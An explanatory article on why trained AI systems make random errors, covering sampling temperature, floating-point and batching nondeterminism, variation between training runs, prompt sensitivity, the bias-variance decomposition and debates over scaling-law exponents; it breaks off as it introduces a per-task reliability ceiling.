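# Random errors in trained AI systems and why extensive training does not remove them

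## What is a random error in a trained AI system?

A random error in a trained AI system is a wrong output that follows no pattern users can identify in advance. For example, a spam filter that has sorted thousands of messages correctly sends one ordinary invoice to the junk folder. A language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, answers forty history questions correctly, then gets one wrong that looked no harder than the rest. A systematic error, by contrast, recurs in the same direction under identifiable conditions. If a filter junks every message written in Welsh, a user who knows this can work around it. Developers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of data, but random errors still occur, partly because of what training does and what developers measure afterwards.

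### Training and test error

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of them. During training, a program runs the model on an example and compares the output with the right answer to calculate a single number, the loss, which is higher when the output is worse. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of examples, and repeats this process many times. For a spam filter, the examples are emails labeled as spam or not spam. For a language model, they are stretches of text, and the right answer is the word or word fragment that comes next.

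Training lowers the average loss across examples. Suppose one setting of the parameters gives a loss of 0.10 on each of 1,000 examples, while another gives 0.05 on 999 of them and 20 on the last. The averages are 0.10 and about 0.07, so the second setting counts as better even though one of its outputs is very bad.

Developers then test the model on examples they kept out of training, called the test set. The share of wrong outputs on this set is the test error. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the two sets of data must stay separate because a deep neural network (a large model with many layers) trained on pure noise will fit its training examples very well and fail on new ones. If nobody uses the test set to choose the model, the success rate on it is an unbiased estimate of accuracy, the probability of a right output on an example drawn at random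 from the same source. With 1,000 test examples and a true accuracy of 95%, the estimate will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy roughly 19 times in 20. Grote and colleagues stress that this guarantee applies before anyone draws the sample, and an unlucky sample can still mislead. The guarantee also no longer holds under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

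Even when the guarantee holds in full, it applies to the whole collection of possible inputs. An accuracy of 95% means that the filter has a 5% chance of misfiling an email picked at random. A user's particular email is either misfiled or not, and the accuracy figure does not show which kinds of email the filter gets wrong. The errors could be spread across all kinds of message or concentrated in invoices. The figure also does not limit how bad a single error can be.

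### Random and systematic error in measurement

The distinction between random and systematic error comes from measurement science, where the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the standard vocabulary. JCGM (2012) defines a measurement error as the measured value minus a reference value. It distinguishes this from a mistake, so even a careful reading of a good thermometer has an error. JCGM divides the total error into a random component, which "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner", and a systematic component, which stays constant or varies predictably. The wording may change, since a new edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, went to ballot in April 2026.

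A kitchen scale might give readings of 1,003, 1,005, 1,004, 1,006 and 1,002 grams for a one-kilogram weight. The readings average 1,004 grams, so the scale seems to have a systematic error of about 4 grams, with random scatter around it. Averaging more readings reduces the effect of the scatter but not the systematic error. Once someone knows about the systematic error, they can correct it by subtracting 4 grams from every reading.

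The vocabulary needs adjustment for AI. JCGM's definitions depend on what happens when someone repeats the measurement, and they allow for systematic errors with unknown causes. By those definitions, a model that gives the same wrong answer to a question every time has a purely systematic error on that question, even if nobody could have predicted the failure. Because users cannot foresee such an error, the definition of random error for AI systems depends on what they can identify in advance, whether or not the error recurs.

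### Three meanings of "random"

People use the word "random" for three different things in AI systems, and the remedies differ.

*Run-to-run variation* is the difference between a fixed model's outputs when it receives the same input several times. A language model may date a treaty to 1648 in one run and to 1658 in the next, largely because the software picks each word at random, with likelier words picked more often. This variation is not always error. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that answers also vary when a question has several reasonable readings, or when the model has no preference between the options. They cite an experiment that forced models to choose which nation's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, the model GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175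 questions meant to exclude both explanations and asked every model each question 20 times. A second language model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The method detects only glaring contradictions, so this figure does not show that the models are consistent in general, but it suggests that some of the variation other researchers have reported is harmless.

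*Training-run variation* means differences between models trained by the same recipe but with different random starting values or data order. Two such models can have nearly the same test error but fail on partly different inputs. This randomness occurs only during training, and its effects are fixed in the finished model, so a user who has only one of the models cannot observe the variation.

*Recurring errors without a visible pattern* are deterministic. If the parameters are fixed and the software adds no randomness, the same input goes through the same arithmetic and produces the same wrong output on every run. These errors look random only in how they are scattered across the possible inputs. Misprints in an old table of logarithms were similar. Everyone who looked up a misprinted entry found the same wrong digit, and nothing about the entry showed that it was wrong. Typesetting the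 same manuscript again would have produced misprints in other places, just as a second training run produces different errors.

A deterministic error can look random to users who don't know which feature of the data caused it. Grote and colleagues describe manipulations of an image that people cannot perceive but that cause a model to make serious errors. On the predominant interpretation, deep learning models pick up predictive features of the data that are invisible to people, so the errors would follow a pattern that users could not see. Grote and colleagues also discuss shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in one setting, such as annotations on the margins of medical images. At a hospital that annotates its images differently, the resulting errors would look haphazard until somebody noticed the annotations, and systematic after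 that. Whether an error counts as random thus depends partly on what users know, so an error can stop being random without any change to the model.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

For numerical outputs there is an exact way to separate consistent error from scatter. The bias is the average output minus the true value. The variance is the average squared distance of the outputs from their own average. Then:

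mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the true value is 10 and five runs of a model give 11, 13, 12, 14 and 10. The average output is 12, so the bias is 2 and bias² is 4. The runs differ from the average by −1, 1, 0, 2 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 10, and dividing by five gives a variance of 2. Bias² and variance add up to 6, which is also the mean squared error calculated directly. The runs miss the true value by 1, 3, 2, 4 and 0, and the squares of these errors add up to 30, which divided by five is 6. The two results always match because the differences from the average add up to zero, so the cross term in the squared error averages to zero. Textbook versions add a third term, the irreducible error, which remains even for the best possible predictor because the input does not determine the answer. It is zero here because the true value is fixed.

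Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define *error-incoherence* as the variance divided by the total error. In the example it is 2/6, or one third. A value of 0 means that the model always makes the same mistake, and a value of 1 means that its errors have no consistent part. Averaging more and more runs of the example model would bring the result to 12, but the bias² of 4 would remain. For probability estimates, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) likewise distinguishes variation between measurements, which repetition may reduce, from error that remains after averaging, which calls for a better representation or better calibration.

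Error-incoherence measures the share of total error that comes from variance, not how much error there is. A better model with a bias² of 0.5 and a variance of 1 has a quarter of the total error in the example, yet its error-incoherence is two thirds. Whether more capable models actually shift in this direction is disputed.

Many tasks have answers that can't be averaged directly, such as option A and option C. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. Bias² is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average distribution over the runs, and variance is the typical distance between that average and a single run. For programming tasks, they record which automated tests the model's code passes as a list of ones and zeros. They generally take at least 30 samples per question, then divide the variance summed over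 questions by the summed error, so questions with large errors count more.

In classical statistics, variance measures how much a model's predictions change when someone retrains it with a different random start or a different sample of data. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one model fixed and vary the run, which changes how a given error is classified. In their multiple-choice tests they also vary the worked examples placed before the question, so the variance there includes some sensitivity to the prompt. Suppose developers train ten spam filters by the same recipe, and two misfile a certain invoice. Across the ten filters, that error is mostly variance. But a user who owns one of the two sees the invoice misfiled every time, so for that filter the error is entirely bias. A language model with an error-incoherence near 0 can therefore still make errors that no user could foresee.

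### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems each answer 80% of questions correctly. System A always fails the same 20 questions in 100 and always gets the other 80 right. System B has a 20% chance of failing any given question on each run, independent of its other runs. Over five runs of the same 100 questions, their results would differ, as simple arithmetic shows.

| | System A | System B |
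|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Questions right in all five runs | 80 | about 33 |
| Questions wrong in all five runs | 20 | almost none |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |

The values in the last row come from scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then applying the squared-error formula. Some researchers measure scatter around the most common answer instead. By that method, System B gets a 1 because its most common answer is right on every question.

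Asking System A the same question again doesn't help, because a wrong answer comes back unchanged. But a user may be able to find the 20 bad questions by testing the system against known answers, and then send those questions elsewhere. System B has no fixed list of bad questions to find. Asking it a question several times exposes most errors, because the answers disagree, and the majority answer is usually right. Repetition can't help when only one attempt is possible, such as when the system sends a payment or deletes a file, and an error could then occur on any request.

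Average accuracy does not show this difference in *reliability*, which is how consistently and predictably a system performs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which deals with AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, includes a measure called outcome consistency, the degree to which a system either always succeeds or always fails at the same task. A's dependable failures count as consistent, as do its successes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes a stricter measure, which is how often all of a set of repeated trials succeed. Over five trials, this is 80% for A and about 33% for B.

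### Hallucination and calibration

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false output that the model presents as correct. A typical example is a citation of a nonexistent journal article, complete with authors, volume and page numbers. The term describes how the output looks to a reader, so it applies whether or not the error recurs. A model may invent the same article in every run, a different one each time, or an article in only one run out of fifty.

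Because a hallucination looks like a correct answer, users would like another signal of doubt, such as a stated probability. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is how well a score separates successes from failures. System A shows why both matter. If it gave 80% confidence to each of its 100 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the user could not tell which 20 were wrong. If it gave 100% to the 80 right answers and 0% to the others, it would be equally well calibrated and make the same number of errors, but the user could identify them before relying on them, and they would no longer be random.

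## Why can the same system give different answers to the same question?

Developers deliberately build the most visible source of run-to-run variation into language models. Other variation comes from rounding in the arithmetic, chance differences in training, and how a user words the question.

### Drawing the next token

A language model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each step, the model calculates a score for every token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which engineers call sampling.

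A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a user asks for the year of the Peace of Westphalia, and the model gives 60% to 1648 (the right year), 30% to 1658 and 10% to 1638. If each year is a single token, the temperature changes the draw as follows, with rounded figures.

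| Temperature | 1648 | 1658 | 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. This removes the error in this example, but a low temperature helps only when the correct token is already the most likely one. If the model had given 60% probability to 1658 and 30% to the correct year, 1648, greedy decoding would produce the wrong year every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would be right in 30% of runs.

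One draw can also change everything after it, because the model calculates each later token from the text so far. Once 1658 is in the answer, the following sentences may build on it.

A formula generates the random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so fixing the seed reproduces the same draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this controls only the randomness of sampling, not numerical differences. Users also don't always have these controls. In the tests for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, had no temperature setting.

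### Rounding and shared servers

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same question, even though it involves no random draw. This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) shuffled and added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero 10,000 times and got 102 different totals.

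*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation for why the order of calculations changes between runs, which is that graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations in parallel and the order depends on how the hardware schedules them. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this for language models. When its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

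They trace the variation to the server instead. To work faster, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its programs split up their sums differently depending on the batch's size. That size varies with how many other people are using the service at the time. The server would produce the same outputs if exactly the same set of requests arrived again, but a user cannot see or control the other requests. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same account.

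The rounding usually doesn't change the text. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that it changes which token is most likely only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show one such change. In one run, their model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from there.

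Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was not an error. The researchers did not count factual errors in the rest of the text.

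The fix was to rewrite the arithmetic programs so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The rewritten programs are slower, because the usual ones change their order to keep the hardware busy. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work. Deterministic modes like these are still optional, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that many testing procedures still rely on the false assumption that greedy decoding is reproducible.

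Rounding can change whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME'24, a small set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. On a larger mathematics test, it was about 1 point. A model of similar size that does not write out long working varied by under 2 points on AIME'24. Long working gives more chances for two possible next tokens to be nearly tied, and when rounding changes which one is chosen, everything after it can differ.

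These figures are for BF16, a common number format that keeps few digits. With the more precise FP32 format, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared, although variation of up to 0.37 points remained on a set of programming problems. Full FP32 needs more memory, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the parameters in BF16 and calculating in FP32.

Agents that carry out long tasks have more sources of variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 15 models released up to mid-2026 ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the setting existed. Many succeeded on some runs of the same task and failed on others. Rounding is only one possible cause, since the reasoning models kept their default sampling and some tasks involved live web browsing.

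### Models from different training runs

Differences between training runs partly determine which errors a finished model makes. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details such as the random starting values, rather than the data, then determine which of these models it produces.

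Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the number of people each infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible (β) and the number of days a person stays infectious (D). Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that rate. If each infected person infects 0.3 people a day for 10 days, infections grow at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day. If each infects 1.2 people a day for one day, the rate is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 as well. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 1.5% at the peak of the second. A program that fits β and D to early data will settle on one pair or another depending on where its search begins.

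The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was of little use in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

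On the ordinary photographs, two of these classifiers gave different labels to 16% of the images on average, although their scores were almost the same. On ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 51%. The team also tested a larger model that had first trained on 300 million other images. Its accuracy on pixelated images was much higher, at 55.5%. Copies of it disagreed on 6% of ordinary images and 25% of ObjectNet. More data reduced the variation considerably, though the comparison overstates the effect because the larger model's copies shared their first stage of training.

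Underspecification may cause one copy of a model to fail where another succeeds, whereas a flaw in the training data, such as the annotations on medical images mentioned earlier, would tend to mislead every copy in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina, varying only the starting values of the last training stage. The versions differed more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) conclude that developers must test directly for each property they need, since a good test score guarantees only accuracy on similar data.

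### When variation between training runs is harmless

Variation between training runs often has almost no effect on a model's overall quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy on the test set averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To check whether keeping only the best runs would help, Jordan split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so most of their advantage had been luck with particular images. He estimated that the runs' true accuracy, measured on an unlimited supply of similar images, had a standard deviation of only 0.03 points.

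Errors on different images were almost independent. One image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If these results were fully independent, both images would be classified correctly in 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% of runs. The actual figure was 21.8%. Each run gets a different handful of difficult images wrong, but the total number of errors barely changes.

Jordan also explains why some variation is to be expected. Networks from repeated training are roughly calibrated as a group, which means that among the images that 30% of them label "cat", about 30% really are cats. For a task with two classes, suppose a share q of the networks puts an example in the first class. By calibration, the example belongs there with probability q. A network picked at random is then wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q). If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as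 0, the variance between networks on that example is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate. For a test set of n examples with independent errors, this gives:

variance of the test error ≈ average error rate / 2n

With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation across networks is about 0.16 percentage points. The formula behind this estimate closely matched the measured variation on 511 two-class tasks. It also follows that the variation could disappear only if the networks agreed on every example, and calibration would then require them all to be right.

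This argument applies to average accuracy on data like the training data. Jordan found that true accuracy varied several times more when the test images differed from the training images. On ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces photographs with drawings, the standard deviation was 0.26 points, compared with 0.03 on ordinary photographs. True accuracy also varied more when training was unstable. When he adapted a language model called BERT-Large to a new task 1,000 times, its estimated true accuracy varied by about 2 points, ten times as much as for a smaller version. Even when average accuracy is stable, that doesn't help a person whose image is classified correctly in only 36% of runs, because the seed determines whether they get a correct result.

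### What determinism changes

Fixing the seed and the order of additions makes a model's errors repeatable. Developers can then reproduce a wrong answer, change one part of the system and see whether the answer changes. Yuan and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell an improvement from random variation without that control.

But repeatability does not make errors rarer. If someone froze all the random draws of System B from the earlier example, it would fail the same 20 or so questions in 100 on every run, like System A. Its errors would be easier to study, but users could no longer detect them by comparing runs. To measure a model, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a nonzero temperature, running the test several times and reporting the average with its uncertainty. When only one run is feasible, they recommend greedy decoding in FP32.

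### Small changes of wording

A deterministic model is guaranteed to repeat its answer only when the input is identical. Rewording a question changes its tokens, and so changes the model's calculations. Training does not guarantee that two questions with the same meaning get the same answer.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined what happens inside the model. A network represents its input as a long list of numbers, which each layer transforms in turn. In an image classifier, the lists for different pictures of the same thing mostly move closer together from layer to layer. Liu and Chu found the opposite in small language models with up to 4 billion parameters. In one of them, the distance between two prompts with the same meaning rose from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They derive an approximate limit on how much rewording can change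 the logarithm of a token's probability:

change in log probability ≤ sensitivity of the output × distance between the two prompts

When the distance is large, this limit permits large changes but does not prove that they occur. The derivation also assumes that the two prompts are close together, which is doubtful at a distance of 70. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and the models became less sensitive to wording.

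Researchers disagree about how sensitive models are to the wording of a question. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that rewording school science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points, though some answers changed from wrong to right. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that crude grading causes much of the apparent sensitivity. They tested seven models with 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. For Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on one science test ranged from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. When a second language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

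*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that an automatic judge's verdicts can change when someone rewords the grading instructions. To guard against this, Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of the answers, and these grades closely matched the judge's. But the human grades also show that a stable average can hide changes on individual questions. On the science test where Gemma-2's average barely moved, 86% of the sampled questions were answered either correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions, this was true of only 52%. For the other 48%, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template.

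The two results are compatible because Hua and colleagues left the questions themselves unchanged, while the paraphrase tests reworded them. Newer models still have this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the agents mostly handled simulated technical faults such as failed connections well, but many did worse when the researchers paraphrased their instructions, and the latest models improved only modestly.

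## Why do more data and more training leave some errors in place?

Developers try to make errors rarer mainly by using more data, larger models and longer training. How much these methods help depends on what causes the error.

### Four sources of error

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict from blood tests which patients have a certain disease. The model's expected error, which is its average error over all the patients it could be used on, has four parts.

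*Irreducible error* is the error that even the best possible predictor makes. If 3 in 10 patients with the same blood values have a disease, the best prediction for all of them is "healthy", which is wrong 30% of the time. Training on more patient records would not lower that error rate. A different test might separate the sick patients from the healthy ones, so the error is irreducible only for a given input.

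*Approximation error* comes from the limits of the model family, the set of functions that a model of a given design and size can represent. If the family contains only straight boundaries between sick and healthy, and the true boundary is curved, even the best straight line misclassifies some patients. Adding records doesn't fix this because the boundary must still be straight, but a larger or different model can represent a curved one.

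*Estimation error* comes from finite data. A sample of 1,000 patients differs by chance from the whole population, and training tends to produce a rule that fits the sample. More records of the same kind reduce this error, though slowly for rare cases. Facts that occur only once in the training data are an extreme example.

*Optimisation error* arises because training stops before it finds the best parameters for the training data. More training steps or a better optimisation method can reduce it.

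The parts add up exactly because each is the gap in error between one predictor and the next in this sequence: the best possible predictor, the best in the family, the best fit to the data, and the model that training produced. The last gap can be negative, since stopping training early sometimes keeps a model from fitting noise.

### How error falls with the number of examples

Learning theory gives exact limits on estimation error in simple cases. Suppose a program chooses among H candidate rules, one of which is always right, and picks any rule that fits all n training examples. A rule with a true error rate above ε gets a random example right with a probability of at most 1 − ε. It therefore fits all n examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). The chance that at least one such bad rule fits everything is at most H × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to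 a small probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability 1 − δ:

error ≤ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / n

With a million candidate rules and δ = 5%, the limit is about 1.7% after 1,000 examples and 0.17% after 10,000. Here ln H measures how complex the set of rules is. For infinite sets, theorists use the VC dimension, d, instead, and the error falls roughly as d/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. No learning method can do much better on every problem, because each has some problem on which its error is still on the order of d/n. More examples keep lowering the error, but no finite number guarantees that it reaches zero.

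This is the favourable case, in which the set contains a perfect rule. Otherwise, the gap between the chosen rule and the best rule in the set may fall only as √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. For large neural networks, d is often so big that the formula allows for an error of 100%, although the networks' actual error is far lower.

### The scaling law for language models

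Researchers therefore fit formulas, known as scaling laws, to the losses they measure. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on varying amounts of text and fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token on new text. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 5% gives a loss of 3.0. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate.

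E is the loss of an ideal predictor and corresponds to irreducible error. It is above zero because people can continue most sentences in several ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from a model's limited size and corresponds to approximation error. B/D^β combines estimation and optimisation error, which the law can't separate because training usually goes through the data about once, so more data also means more training steps.

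Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The published uncertainty ranges were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 experiments and Hoffmann's team probably ran fewer than 500. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists the corrected values as E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

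Hoffmann and colleagues also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model size and amount of data, the corrected law gives a loss of about 1.97, the sum of a floor of 1.817, a size term of 0.081 and a data term of 0.075. Ten times as much data would lower the loss to 1.93, and unlimited data would lower it only to 1.90. Reducing it further would require a larger model, and no model could get below 1.82. At that floor, even an ideal predictor's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among six equally likely tokens, since e^1.817 is about 6.

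Other data give similar results. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) finds a floor of about 1.87 on a different collection of web text, with both exponents set equal at 0.353. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) applies the same formula to a model trained on data from biological cells instead of text.

The floor, E, depends on how many correct ways a text can continue, so it is different from an error rate on questions. "My sister's name is" has thousands of correct continuations and adds a lot to E, while "Water consists of oxygen and" has essentially one and adds very little. A model can therefore have a high loss on text and still answer a factual question correctly every time.

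### What it costs to halve the loss

If a term falls as 1/N^α, halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource N, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10^(1/α) times as much. Small differences in α therefore greatly change how much of the resource is needed.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | To halve | To cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Computing power, fit without a floor | about 1 million times | 10^20 times |
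| 0.10 | Generous round figure for fits without a floor | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.178 | Computing power, fit with a floor | about 49 times | about 415,000 times |
| 0.34 | Parameters, fit with a floor | about 8 times | about 870 times |
| 0.50 | Simulations that average random samples | 4 times | 100 times |

The figure of 8 times for an exponent of 0.34 applies only to the size term. To halve everything above the floor, developers must also halve the data term. With the corrected constants, halving both terms takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the data. This requires about 49 times the computing power, which is roughly proportional to parameters times data.

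The exponents below 0.1 come from fits without a floor. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a law in which the whole loss falls as a power of the amount of computation, with an exponent of 0.057. Leaving out the floor lowers the exponent. Suppose the true floor is 2, and 49 times as much computation lowers the loss from 3 to 2.5. The part above the floor halves, which gives an exponent of ln 2/ln 49, or about 0.178. The whole loss falls by only a sixth, so fitting it without a floor gives an exponent of ln(3/2.5)/ln 49, or about 0.047.

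Pearce and Song tested this explanation by generating artificial loss curves from the corrected law, for 20 model sizes from 790 to 1.58 billion parameters, and fitting Kaplan's formula to them. The fit gave an exponent of 0.069, although the law that produced the data had an exponent of 0.178. The missing floor only partly explains this difference. Kaplan's team had also studied smaller models and left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up much of a small model. Pearce and Song recommend that future studies count all parameters and include a floor.

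### The argument that scaling can't reach scientific reliability

*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) argues that the small exponents make language models unsuitable for scientific use. The paper compares a model's loss with the error of a computer simulation. Monte Carlo simulations, which average many random samples, have an exponent of 0.5, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times the computing power, which scientists already consider demanding. The same improvement takes 10 billion times the resources with an exponent of 0.1, and 10^20 times with 0.05. The paper concludes that bringing language models up to scientific standards is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

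The "wall" in the title would formally be a negative exponent, where more resources make a model worse. Coveney and Succi agree that this has not happened, but say the exponents are too small to sustain further progress. One cause they propose is that a network turns inputs with a bell-shaped distribution into outputs with a different distribution, which lets it learn but may make extreme values more common. Averages over such data settle slowly, so uncertainty would persist however much data developers add. Coveney and Succi also cite Calude and Longo's mathematical result that large data sets contain many accidental correlations simply because they are large. Both mechanisms are plausible, but they do not use either to calculate what the exponent should be.

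The argument depends on treating the loss as an error that could fall to zero. But if the lowest possible loss on text is about 1.8, no amount of computing power can reduce a loss of 1.97 to a tenth of that value, and even an ideal predictor would fail the same test. Coveney and Succi call the loss a "pseudo-metric" and concede that slightly wrong next-word predictions often don't matter, and that a rising loss has occasionally accompanied better performance.

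In a follow-up paper, *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026), Succi, Coveney and Hansen accept for the sake of argument that the loss has a floor, but say that scaling is still unsustainable. They calculate a "running exponent", the percentage fall in the total loss for each 1% increase in resources. As the model grows, the floor makes up more of the total loss, so the running exponent drops from about 1/3 to below 0.1. They infer that the larger exponent is irrelevant to today's models.

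The calculation is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion about reliability. The running exponent equals the ordinary exponent multiplied by the share of the loss above the floor. For a model of Chinchilla's size, that share is about 8%, so the running exponent for computing power is about 0.014, even lower than the figures in the follow-up. A model at the floor would have a running exponent of zero, and nobody could improve its predictions of text. A small running exponent may therefore mean only that little avoidable loss remains. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) likewise notes that at large enough budgets the floor dominates and every way of dividing the budget between parameters and data works equally well.

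Succi and colleagues also give a geometric reason for small exponents, which they take from Sharma and Kaplan. Suppose the data vary in m independent directions, and a model approximates a smooth function by dividing the space into small cubes with sides of length s. It then needs N = 1/s^m cubes. With a straight-line approximation inside each cube, the squared error is proportional to s^4, or N^(−4/m). If m is 100, the exponent is 0.04. They conclude that the exponent must be below 0.1 whenever m is above 40. However, they introduce 4/m as a lower bound on the exponent, so the exponent itself could still be above 0.1.

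Extrapolation also makes such forecasts less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the law of Hoffmann and colleagues to small training runs and uses it to predict larger ones. In one test, the predictions got worse as the larger runs used more computing power, up to 50 times that of the largest run in the fit. A forecast for about 10 billion times the resources goes far beyond anything researchers have checked. The exponents also describe particular training methods. Hoffmann and colleagues note that theory would allow exponents of about 0.5 in simple cases, and urge developers to look for methods that raise them.

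Part of the argument still holds despite these objections. Even with a floor on the loss, cutting the avoidable part to a tenth takes about 415,000 times the computing power, so developers can't remove the remaining errors just by making the same kind of model bigger.

### A reliability ceiling for each task

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a limit from information theory that doesn't depend on exponents. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves:

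R* = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y)

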